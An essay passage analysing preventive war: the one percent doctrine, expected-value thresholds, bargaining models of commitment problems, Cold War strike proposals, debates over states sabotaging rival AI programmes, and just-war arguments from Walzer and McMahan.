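The terrorism scholar Jessica Stern and the law professor Jonathan Wiener call such dangers countervailing risks. They argue in *Precaution Against Terrorism* (2006) that any action to reduce one risk may introduce others, and that a government should add them all up before it acts. Waldron adds that a war fought to remove one unlikely threat can leave a country without the forces to deal with the next, which he thought had happened to the United States in Iraq.

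Another weakness is that the rule leaves out the value of learning more before acting. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a threat to a million people, inspectors could establish for certain whether the threat is real. There is a 99 percent chance that they would find no threat and nobody would die. There is a 1 percent chance that they would find one, in which case the government would go to war and 400,000 people would die, half of them in the war and half from the danger that remained. The expected loss is 1 percent of 400,000, or 4,000 lives, compared with 10,000 for doing nothing and 202,000 for going to war at once. The inspection would be worth carrying out even if it did harm equivalent to 5,000 deaths.

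An inspection is worth nothing to a government that has decided to treat the threat as certain, because it can only confirm what the government already assumes. Even if inspectors go and find nothing, that may not change the decision. Waldron guesses that many people who favoured invading Iraq would have put the chance that such a regime had or was developing forbidden weapons at one in three or one in five. If the chance starts at one in three, and inspectors would detect a real programme nine times out of ten and never raise a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers it to about 5 percent. That is far below the 25 percent at which the war breaks even, but still five times the threshold in the rule. Stern and Wiener note that UN inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002 and found no such weapons, but that this did not persuade US intelligence agencies.

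The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* (2012) suggests that the doctrine can also distort the analysis of threats. If a government commits billions of dollars to a response before studying the threat, its analysts will be under pressure to justify the spending. Its example is American missile defence, which had cost $35 billion and had failed 7 of its 15 highly controlled tests by 2011, yet continued because a missile strike would be so devastating. Missile defence could still be worth the money if the expected loss from a strike were large enough, but someone would have to calculate that loss.

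### The case for a low bar

Most people who find the one percent rule attractive are probably drawn to a weaker idea that is correct. As the philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was criticising a *Nature* editorial that had dismissed warnings about extinction from AI as fearmongering, but he takes the principle to apply to any hazard.

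One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals for the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected angrily, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, found that NASA's engineers estimated the risk at closer to 1 in 100.

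If NASA had followed the one percent rule, it would have postponed the Challenger launch, and it would have been right. The agency would have lost some time and money while it waited for warmer weather. If the only way to prevent the explosion had been to destroy the launch site with people in it, the same 1 in 100 chance would not have been nearly enough to justify it.

Institutions that handle risk well take account of this difference. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, and on criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Doctors can set a low bar because keeping a healthy person in for tests does little harm. If judges used a one percent standard and the evidence against each defendant just met it, they would imprison ninety-nine innocent people for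 each guilty one.

One percent is also not especially small by the standards of ordinary safety work, and an official who ignored a one percent chance of losing a city would be reckless. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (Lewis, 2022) gives examples from aviation and asteroid defence of people routinely guarding against risks of around one in a million. Price calculates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights.

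A better defence of treating a one percent chance as higher is that estimates of rare events are unreliable. Stern and Wiener cite a list by the political scientist Peter Feaver of weapons programmes that turned out to be more advanced than US intelligence had believed, including the Soviet Union's in 1949, China's in 1964, Iraq's in 1991 and Libya's in 2003. An official who knew this history could reasonably suspect that a reported one percent was too low. But the list leaves out programmes that analysts overestimated, so we can't tell from it how often they err in each direction.

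Suppose the official thinks there is one chance in ten that the analysts are badly mistaken, and that the real probability is 30 percent if they are and 1 percent if they aren't. Weighting the two by their likelihood gives 3.9 percent. That is almost four times the original estimate and a good reason to spend more on precautions, but it isn't 25 percent, let alone 100. If the one percent was a guess to begin with, there may be no real estimate to correct. The Soufan Center argues that when such a figure comes from pure conjecture, the true chance could be anything from zero to certainty.

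Another argument is that some losses, such as a city lost because a government delayed, cannot be undone. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), he warns that "irreversible" is ambiguous, since time moves in one direction and every loss is therefore irreversible in some sense. One useful way to understand irreversibility is in terms of the value of staying flexible until more is known.

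This argument supports watching a suspect, securing nuclear material or sending inspectors, because each leaves the government free to do more later. It gives much less support to war, because the deaths war causes are also irreversible. The exception is when waiting would destroy the last chance to act. Even then, how much the government should sacrifice for that chance depends on how probable the threat is.

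This supports a low bar for investigating a threat and a much higher one for using force. In the example, a 0.0125 percent chance would justify the police operation, while the war would need a 25 percent chance. The bar for war is 2,000 times higher because the war costs 2,000 times as much. The one percent rule sets a single threshold for both, which is too high for cheap precautions and too low for wars.

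### Precaution against terrorism

Environmental regulators had been arguing about these questions for years before September 11. Stern and Wiener mainly argue that the 2002 National Security Strategy amounted to adopting the precautionary principle against terrorism. Bush warned at West Point about waiting for threats to materialize. Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, made much the same point that year when she said that people who smell smoke don't wait for the house to burn down.

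The Bush administration favoured precaution on war but cited scientific uncertainty as a reason not to act on climate change, and one of its officials compared the precautionary principle to a unicorn. European governments that favoured precaution about food and chemicals wanted firmer evidence before a war. Stern and Wiener want both sides to notice this and judge each precaution by its consequences. Petzold similarly asks whether, under Cheney's rule, a one percent chance of disastrous climate change should also count as a certainty.

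Some precautionary principles, though, are much more careful than Cheney's remark. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the version that governments adopted at the Rio Earth summit in 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under that wording, governments must still consider what a measure costs. The French economist Olivier Godard, whom Stern and Wiener discuss in a footnote, argued that the Iraq war did not fit the more sophisticated versions, because these require risk analysis and a response in proportion to the danger. Stern and Wiener agree, but say the war does fit the aggressive versions, which lack those requirements.

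The aggressive versions also shift the burden of proof, as Rice did with Iraq. Under them, for instance, a chemical company has to show that its product is safe. In the London Review of Books (2004), David Runciman read Tony Blair's case for the war as placing the burden on those who played down the danger. This can be sensible when the suspect has the relevant information and can hand it over. But Stern and Wiener point out how hard it is to prove a negative. If Saddam Hussein had disclosed some weapons, people would have suspected him of hiding more, and if he had insisted that he had none, they would have accused him of stonewalling. Questioning a suspect can't help establish the truth if every possible answer increases suspicion.

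Stern and Wiener accept that a catastrophic attack could justify acting on uncertain evidence, but they want governments to carry out what they call a full portfolio analysis first. This covers the risk an action would reduce, the new risks it would create, any side benefits, and what the same money and troops could do elsewhere. It also has to allow for the enemy's reaction, because terrorists, unlike pollutants, adapt. They quote Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, who asked in 2003 whether America was capturing, killing or deterring more terrorists than its enemies were recruiting.

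They also recommend a White House office in which experts would review counterterrorism measures and wars in advance. The White House already reviews the costs and benefits of major health and environmental regulations, but they found no comparable check on counterterrorism or war.

That would be better than no review, but the office would still depend on secret intelligence and answer to the president whose plans it was judging. It could easily produce an impressive number to support a decision already made. Asking it to publish the break-even probability might help, since that can be calculated from the harms and benefits of acting, without estimating how likely the threat is. Critics could then ask officials whether they believed the probability of the threat was above 25 percent.

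John Yoo, a law professor who had worked in Bush's Justice Department, proposed building a calculation like this into the law of self-defence, according to Stern and Wiener. His cost-benefit test would weigh the probability and consequences of an attack with weapons of mass destruction against the effectiveness and cost of preventing it. The test would permit force long before Webster or the UN Charter would. But it would still forbid the war in the example at a one percent chance, so even this very permissive test is stricter than the one percent rule.

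### Rounding small chances down to zero

Some philosophers have proposed the opposite of Cheney's rule, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero. They are trying to solve a problem with expected value. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, illustrates the problem with a mugger who asks for a wallet containing $1 and promises to pay back $1 billion tomorrow. On a simple calculation of expected money, anyone who thinks there is more than one chance in a billion that he is honest should hand over the wallet. A victim who rounds such a tiny chance down to zero has no reason to do so.

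Proposals to ignore small probabilities usually set the threshold far below one percent. The eighteenth-century French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. He reasoned that sensible people ignore that risk. Somebody could therefore, without contradiction, round anything below 1 in 10,000 down to zero and anything above 1 in 100 up to certainty. Both rules replace a probability with zero or one once it crosses a threshold, so they share several faults.

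Rounding a small probability to zero or to certainty discards information needed to compare options. Rethink Priorities imagines someone choosing between two free missile launchers to stop an asteroid, one with a 1 in a billion chance of working and the other with half that chance. Anyone who has rounded both chances to zero has no reason to prefer the better launcher. The one percent rule causes the same problem by rounding up. If a government treats two equally deadly threats as certain but can deal with only one, it has no reason to choose the likelier one.

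How the options are described also matters, as it did with the four terrorist groups. Pruss (2022) shows this with a lottery that pays a random whole number of dollars, from minus one up to some enormous figure. The lottery is obviously worth playing, but every prize is extremely improbable, so a player who ignored all improbable outcomes would have nothing left to consider. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* describes one way to fix this, which is to rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends. This works for the lottery, but it is unsatisfactory for someone worried about catastrophes, because they are at one of the ends being ignored.

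Rethink Priorities prefers to defend rounding tiny probabilities down by arguing that evidence is usually too coarse to tell them apart, so a person may be entitled to ignore them all. This is close to the argument that unreliable estimates justify treating a small chance as a large one. The same ignorance can hardly support rounding in both directions, and it is safer to conclude that it supports neither unless there is some further reason to think the estimate is too high or too low.

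*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) makes the most practical objection to ignoring risks below some threshold. Suppose a chemical gives each person exposed to it a one in a million chance of dying. In a town of 10,000 people, there is about a 1 percent chance that anyone will die, and the council may decide that this is negligible. If 500 such councils each ignore the risk, five million people will be exposed and at least one of them will almost certainly die.

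Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that the threshold would have to apply to the whole population over time and account for other chemicals that regulators might approve later. Regulators cannot do that calculation, and if they could, they would not need a threshold.

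## Why states strike before a rival grows stronger

Unlike a regulated chemical, a rival state can bargain, make promises, and hide what it is building. The best-known explanation of preventive war starts from this bargaining and shows how two governments can still go to war when both know it is wasteful.

### A promise the stronger side would break

War destroys lives and wealth, so it leaves less to divide. Two governments that could foresee the outcome of a war should be able to agree to similar terms without fighting, and share what they saved. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach such agreements.

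One of Fearon's answers is that governments have private information and good reasons to lie about it. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians because they would have dismissed a boast, and revealing how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

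His other answer is the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither state hides anything from the other. A rising state cannot guarantee that it won't use its strength later, so a peaceful bargain made today may not hold.

Suppose two states, A and B, both want a province worth 100. War would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take the whole province. A has a 70 percent chance of winning, so on average war gives A 60 and B 20. These add up to 80 rather than 100 because the war costs the two states 20 in total. Any deal that gives A between 60 and 80, and B the rest, leaves both at least as well off as fighting.

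Now B begins to arm, and A can see it. Once B has finished, A's chance of winning a war will be 40 percent. War would then give B 50, so B will refuse any deal that offers it less, and A can get at most 50. A attacks now because fighting now gives it 60.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War before B arms | 60 | 20 |
| Deal before B arms | 60 to 80 | 20 to 40 |
| War after B arms | 30 | 50 |
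| Deal after B arms | 30 to 50 | 50 to 70 |

Both A and B would do better under a permanent deal that gave A 65 and B 35 than by fighting now, and B would gladly promise to keep it. But once B has armed, it can get 50 by fighting, so it will want to renegotiate. A can foresee this, and there is no world government to enforce B's promise.

In general, A attacks when the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the joint cost of war. Here the fall is 30 points, worth 30, and the joint cost is 20, so A attacks. If B's new weapons would only cut A's chance to 55 percent, A would lose 15 by letting B arm. It could still get as much as 65 from a deal, so it would have no reason to fight.

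The speed of the change also matters. Powell (2006) showed this in *War as a Commitment Problem*, using a model in which the prize yields its value over time. Suppose the province yields 5 a year for twenty years. If B can arm within a year, it can give A at most the first year's yield to placate it. A would get that 5 and at most 48 of the remaining 95, or 53 in all, which is less than the 60 it expects from fighting now. If B needs ten years to arm, it can give A a decade's yield, worth 50, and A can expect between 10 and 30 from what is left. A then does at least as well by keeping the peace. A shift in power must therefore be both large and fast to cause a war this way.

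Powell found the same mechanism in disputes over places that make whoever holds them stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up a mountain pass may be unable to resist the next demand. He also used the commitment problem to fill a gap in explanations based on private information, which imply that states would stop fighting once they understood each other. Britain, however, went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted.

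In this model A is not afraid that B will attack. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army, and a stronger Russia would not have had to invade anybody to hurt them, because it could simply have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. A Russian promise to hold back would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. (Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. It made German leaders readier to run the risk.)

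That is different from Cheney's worry about a bomb in an American city, and it makes preventive war harder to rule out. The UN panel of 2004 wanted evidence that an enemy specifically intended to attack. In Fearon's model, A has a reason to fight even though its rival has no such intention.

B can avoid being attacked by limiting its own strength. It could stop arming when A's chance of winning had fallen to 50 percent, because A's loss would then only equal the joint cost of war. European powers that gained territory sometimes did something similar by letting their neighbours take compensating gains. But limiting its strength protects B only if A can see that B has stopped arming.

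### When the rival may not be arming at all

Suppose A cannot tell whether B is arming. If B is not arming, A's chance of winning stays at 70 percent and a deal could give it as much as 80. If B is arming, waiting leaves A with at most 50, while fighting now still gives it 60.

If there is a 50 percent chance that B is arming, waiting is worth up to 65 to A on average, so A should wait. At 90 percent, waiting is worth up to 53, so A should fight. The break-even probability, at which waiting and fighting are worth the same, is two thirds. It equals the two sides' combined losses from war (20) divided by what A would lose if B armed (30).

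This is the best case for peace, because it assumes that B concedes as much as it can. If the two sides always split the savings from avoiding war evenly, waiting would give A 70 or 40, and the break-even probability would drop to one third. A state under suspicion can therefore make itself somewhat safer by conceding more.

In the best case, a one percent chance would justify an attack only if the two sides' combined losses from the war were as small as 0.3, in a dispute over something worth 100. Few governments have had the chance to fight a war with losses that small, though many have expected to.

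The calculation treats the chance that B is arming as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, asked where that chance comes from. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, which a government can decide against. If A can see everything B does, the threat of preventive war keeps the peace, because B will not waste money on arms that would provoke an attack.

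This fails if B can arm in secret. B may be tempted to do so and present A with the result. A knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that B is arming.

A simplified version of their argument, with the same numbers, shows why some of these wars are mistakes even if nobody is foolish. Suppose arming costs B 6, and A gets the best terms available whenever there is peace. If A never attacked, B would always arm and end up with 44 instead of 20. If B always armed, A would always attack. But if A always attacked, B would save its 6 by not arming. The only stable result is therefore for both sides to be unpredictable. B arms two thirds of the time, which makes A indifferent between fighting and waiting, and A attacks four fifths of the time, which makes B indifferent about arming.

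In this result, one attack in three hits a state that was not arming. A knows this rate and has no better policy.

When each side loses less from war, mistaken attacks become more common. If each side lost 5 instead of 10, the break-even probability would fall to one third. B would then arm only a third of the time, so two thirds of A's attacks would be mistaken. A government with an overwhelming army should expect more of its strikes to be mistaken, because fear of attack has already deterred most of the states it threatens from arming. Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq.

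Real governments don't choose at random, but the model only requires that A cannot tell an arming B from an innocent one, which is common. It also assumes that A's suspicions are accurate on average. Intelligence agencies under pressure to find a threat would be wrong more than one time in three. Inspectors would do better than either, because a B that expects them to discover its weapons has no reason to build any.

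Uncertainty can also favour peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a later paper on shifts in power, argues that models of the commitment problem predict too many wars because they treat the coming shift as known. If a state thinks its chance of winning could fall by anything from 0 to 30 points, with an average of 15, it expects to lose 15 by waiting, which is less than the 20 that war would destroy. The effect of doubt on a government probably depends on whether the doubt is about how economies and armies will develop or about what a rival is hiding.

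### Fear of being struck first

A state may also attack because it thinks the other side is about to. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a fair fight. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it.

This problem gets worse the more it helps to attack first. Suppose that, in the example of the province worth 100, A has a 65 percent chance of winning if it attacks first but only 50 percent if B does. They have settled on 58 for A and 42 for B. Attacking first would give A 55 or B 40, so both prefer the settlement. But A would get only 40 if B attacked first, and B only 25 if A did. A should strike if it thinks the chance that B will is more than about 17 percent, and B should strike if it thinks the chance that A will is more than about 12 percent.

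The American economist Thomas Schelling called the danger "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in 1960. He illustrated it with a householder who comes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In the example of A and B, A's one in six threshold gives B a reason to be nervous, and A has more reason to strike if B is nervous.

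Fearon doubts that this spiral could start a war by itself. If both sides prefer peace as long as the other keeps it, they have a simple coordination problem and should be able to solve it by talking. He cites an earlier paper in which Powell argued that no such spiral occurs between rational enemies. The spiral alone does not explain 1914 either. European leaders then held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until July and began to worry about that advantage only late in the crisis.

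But something else, such as a faulty radar warning or a badly timed military exercise, can create the first suspicion. When striking first brings a large advantage, even a small suspicion is enough to prompt an attack. If the advantage exceeds 20 points in this example, no division of the province satisfies both sides, because the amounts each could expect from striking first add up to more than 100. This condition has the same form as the one for preventive war because, as Powell explains, a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power.

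### Proposals for war on the Soviet Union

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew the monopoly would not last. Few shifts in power between two hostile states have been larger or more clearly foreseen.

Early in the Cold War, some people in the West favored attacking the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the country. His public proposal was closer to an ultimatum that Moscow accept international control of atomic weapons or face war. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the US navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards Orvil Anderson,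 the general who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week if given the order.

The Truman administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson. President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. His advisers had already considered the idea that spring in NSC-68, the secret paper that set out American strategy for the Cold War. Their first objection was that it would not work. The United States could hit the Soviet Union hard with atomic bombs, but they did not expect Moscow to surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and allies would doubt Washington had tried everything else. Those doubts would make it hard to build a decent order afterwards.

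President Eisenhower returned to the question in 1953, wondering in a private memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start the war at the best moment. By August 1954 he was telling reporters he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed such a war. He had asked his officers what they would do with a ruined territory stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

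In the model's terms, these men thought the war would do more harm than the shift in power would. The moral objection was separate and seems to have been sincere, but nobody had to rely on it alone. The advocates were right that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy American cities. It never did so, although the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that luck played some part. The case shows at least that a huge and predictable shift in power between enemies does not have to end in war. In the early 1960s, Washington also considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

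### Attacking a rival's AI programme

Hendrycks and colleagues mention Russell because they expect governments to reason about AI the same way. They write about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of it might learn to track every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or to shoot down whatever they fired. A state that built it and lost control of it would endanger everybody. They argue that rivals would try to prevent either outcome.

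Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids for dominance must expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would begin with spying, then have hackers or insiders quietly degrade the AI model's training. They could then openly launch cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They think this situation already exists, and governments need only recognise it and keep it stable.

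This closely resembles Debs and Monteiro's case of visible arming, in which the threat of attack keeps the peace because nobody starts a project that others are sure to destroy. It therefore depends on states being able to see what their rivals are building. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a rival's code and report only whether it follows the rules. They also want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means and to put large datacentres far from cities. Without good inspections, states would attack projects that were no danger to anyone.

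Michael Mazarr works at RAND, an American research organisation that advised on nuclear strategy in the Cold War. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He sees no obvious point at which a rival's AI becomes intolerable, and he expects each side to watch the other with an intensity close to paranoia. He also argues that the Cold War analogy is backwards, because mutual destruction kept the peace when neither side could gain by striking first, whereas the new proposal depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

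His other objection is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This is a stronger argument against missile strikes than against hacking, since hackers might need to spoil only one training run. But the lack of a clear threshold is a problem for every method of attack.

Burdette and Demelash's RAND paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the variables that would push a government towards attacking over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches humans across a broad range of tasks. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low. It also finds, less expectedly, that a state would be more likely to attack to keep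 a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. That fits the model, since a monopolist may be able to fight without suffering much damage and has the most to lose when others catch up. The United States was in roughly this position before 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's 1995 paper to reach a gloomier answer. It focuses mainly on the commitment problem and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

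Fearon himself argues that AGI will not change the military balance between nuclear powers enough to justify attacking first, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to get thousands of steps right at the first attempt, with no realistic way to rehearse. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random or smuggle a few into the attacker's own cities. North Korea has a tiny economy and is still quite safe from invasion. A country that can destroy several of its enemy's cities whatever happens is not exposed to conquest, even if it is much weaker in every other way, so a preventive war would avert a smaller shift in power than it appears to.

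This is a strong argument about what AI will be able to do, but governments act on what they believe it will do, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out elsewhere in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A leader convinced that a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence has the same motive to attack whether or not the belief is true. Mueller also notes that China may not see things this way. It might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, then steal or copy it and put it to better use.

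Mazarr is also calmer because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields. If he is right, the shift may be too slow to satisfy Powell's condition, like the ten-year rearmament in the example. But small steps can still come quickly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building new AI systems, and warn that this feedback could give one state a decisive lead very quickly. They add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to strike in a crisis.

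Another approach is to address the commitment problem directly. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. The simplest way is a public promise, which rivals might believe because breaking it would damage America's reputation. But the gains from breaking it might be so large that even an aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it had the lead, and then renege. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A later president may also want different things, or the same president may once nobody can resist. And American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained by it.

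So the paper also considers steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to crush its rivals even if it wanted to. The most effective of these depend on technology that does not exist yet. If a rival were certain that the United States would gain a lead large enough to crush it, reassuring that rival would be very hard, according to the paper.

A rival is easier to dissuade from striking when it is unsure of the threat. To strike, it has to believe that a decisive lead is technically possible, that America is about to get one and that America would use it to destroy the rival's independence. If the rival thinks each of these is 80 percent likely given the ones before, the chance of all three is about 51 percent. If striking is worthwhile only when that chance is above two thirds, the rival would do better to wait. A government that thought its survival was at stake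 would probably have a much lower threshold, but reassurance could still help by bringing its estimate below that threshold.

That assumes a rival who responds to probabilities. If American restraint brought the estimate down from 51 percent to 5, a government that minimised its expected loss might well call off an attack, but one that followed the one percent rule would still go ahead.

Such a government might still hold back if it expected the attack to fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prioritise avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes. They would make the country's AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without slowing American progress. Mazarr's alternative also relies mainly on resilience, along with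 formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Neither side would have to trust the other's intentions. But Mueller points out in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that some attacks on AI would cost very little to attempt, and a government has little reason to forgo such an attack just because it will probably fail.

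## Whether it can be right to kill in order to prevent

In the bargaining example, state A had a motive to attack because its chance of winning was about to fall, but that motive doesn't justify a war. Anyone making a moral case for preventive war has to explain why a government may kill people in another country who have not attacked anybody.

### The case for striking early

The usual argument is that a state may use force to defend its people, and that against some enemies, waiting for the attack would make defence impossible or far bloodier. So if the evidence is good and peaceful means have failed, the state may strike early.

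The American philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, gives a reason to think that preventive killing can be right. All defence is preventive, because nobody can defend himself against a blow that has already landed. McMahan imagines a patient whose illness will completely paralyse him for a time, starting in about a week. An old enemy says he will kill the patient then, and the patient finds the plan worked out in the enemy's diary. The police decide that the patient is deluded, and only one hospital can keep him alive, so he cannot move elsewhere. McMahan thinks the patient may kill his enemy now if there is no other way to survive. The law forbids such killings partly because the police are supposed to make them unnecessary, but the police have failed this patient, and states have no police to call.

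Defenders of the 2002 National Security Strategy relied mainly on the second premise because they doubted that deterrence would work on terrorists. "We cannot let our enemies strike first," the White House wrote. In October 2003 Cheney ridiculed critics who said the threat from Iraq had not been imminent, asking since when terrorists and tyrants had been "politely putting us on notice before they strike".

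Robert Delahunty and John Yoo, in *The "Bush Doctrine"*, defend the strategy on broader grounds. They compare preventive war to humanitarian intervention, in which a state uses force without having been attacked, and they would allow force that improves global welfare. They think Security Council approval might be desirable as a matter of policy, but they call the Council "all but hapless" and point out that states have fought dozens or even hundreds of wars without its permission.

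Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, sees preventive war as one example of a much wider shift from responding to past events to preventing future harms. In a 2006 book quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he called this shift "one of the most significant but unnoticed trends in the world today". Governments also detain suspects and order vaccinations because of what might happen. In its description of his later book, *The Preventive State* (2025), the publisher Encounter Books asks whether a government should compel an inoculation that might kill hundreds of people while saving millions.

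Dershowitz wants a body of law to govern all such decisions, and he begins with two kinds of error. A judge can miss a threat by granting bail to a defendant who then flees, or act on a false alarm by jailing one who would have come to court. According to the Kirk Center's *The Preventive State*, a review of the book, the question is how many errors of each kind a society can endure. In a passage quoted by the blog Elder of Ziyon (2025), Dershowitz asks this about Iran too, treating military action to destroy or set back its nuclear programme as a current issue of prevention.

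Comparing errors this way is better than looking only at missed threats, as Cheney did. But courts see thousands of defendants and can learn how many flee, and a judge who wrongly jails someone can release him next week. Governments have few comparable cases from which to learn how often a feared attack would have come, and they can't undo a mistaken war. The Claremont Review of Books also doubted that law could govern such decisions, asking why, if it could, the existing rules on force had failed so badly.

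The second premise compares a small war now with a large one later, but only the war now is certain. The philosopher Steven Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, adds that the early war may not be small, because if the danger lies in what a country's rulers intend, the attacker will probably have to overthrow them. Lee also quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who wrote that it is "almost never possible to know with enough certainty that war is inevitable".

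### Walzer and the soldiers in their barracks

In the spring of 1967 the American philosopher Michael Walzer toured the United States to speak against the Vietnam War. When Israel attacked Egypt that June, he defended the attack just as passionately. He told Haaretz (2026) that some people found this inconsistent, and that he wanted to explain that there are both just and unjust wars.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer allows a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to harm it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. The enemy does not have to be hours from attacking. But a rival's growing strength is not enough, so Walzer would not let state A attack state B merely because B was arming to get a better bargain.

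Walzer objects to preventive war partly because of the people it kills. He writes that a state acting on a threat that has not yet materialised makes war on soldiers "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities". They are training or peeling potatoes, like the attacker's own soldiers.

Earlier writers on just war held similar views. McMahan quotes the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who wrote in 1539 that there is just cause for war only "when harm has been inflicted". Reichberg and Syse (2025), in *Preventive war is wrong*, draw on the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius to condemn the June 2025 attacks on Iran.

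McMahan thinks this tradition is too strict. If soldiers become legitimate targets only by actively threatening someone, no preventive war can be just, however strong the evidence. He also thinks a person can lose the right not to be attacked before becoming an active threat.

### What makes someone liable

McMahan says a person is liable to attack if, because of something he is responsible for, attacking him would not wrong him. Being dangerous is not enough. He imagines a five-year-old whose rare combination of genes makes him more than 99 percent likely to become a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. The child torments animals but has committed no crime. McMahan thinks it might be right to lock him up for life, but that doing so would wrong him, and that society would have to go to great lengths to make his life as normal and happy as possible. It would be like quarantining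 someone with an infectious disease. Society would owe much less to a convicted murderer, because he brought his imprisonment on himself.

The enemy in the paralysis example is different because he has planned a murder. McMahan thinks a person can also become liable through a lesser offence that makes a later attack more likely. He describes a violent husband who is holding his wife captive and will leave in two days for a year's military service. Two days of captivity would not justify killing him, and he is not about to attack her. But she reasonably fears that he will kill her before he goes, and McMahan thinks the captivity and the danger together could justify killing him in his sleep.

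This has a parallel in war. If Iraq had possessed an arsenal of forbidden weapons in 2003, it would have been breaking the 1991 ceasefire and endangering other countries. McMahan thinks that might have made Iraq liable to preventive action by the countries at risk. But Iraq had no such arsenal, and McMahan thinks there was no good reason to believe it did.

He finds a stronger case in Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor, partly because he believed it had killed nobody. Most accounts say that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer died. That is few for an act of war, but even this example raises the question of whom a state may kill.

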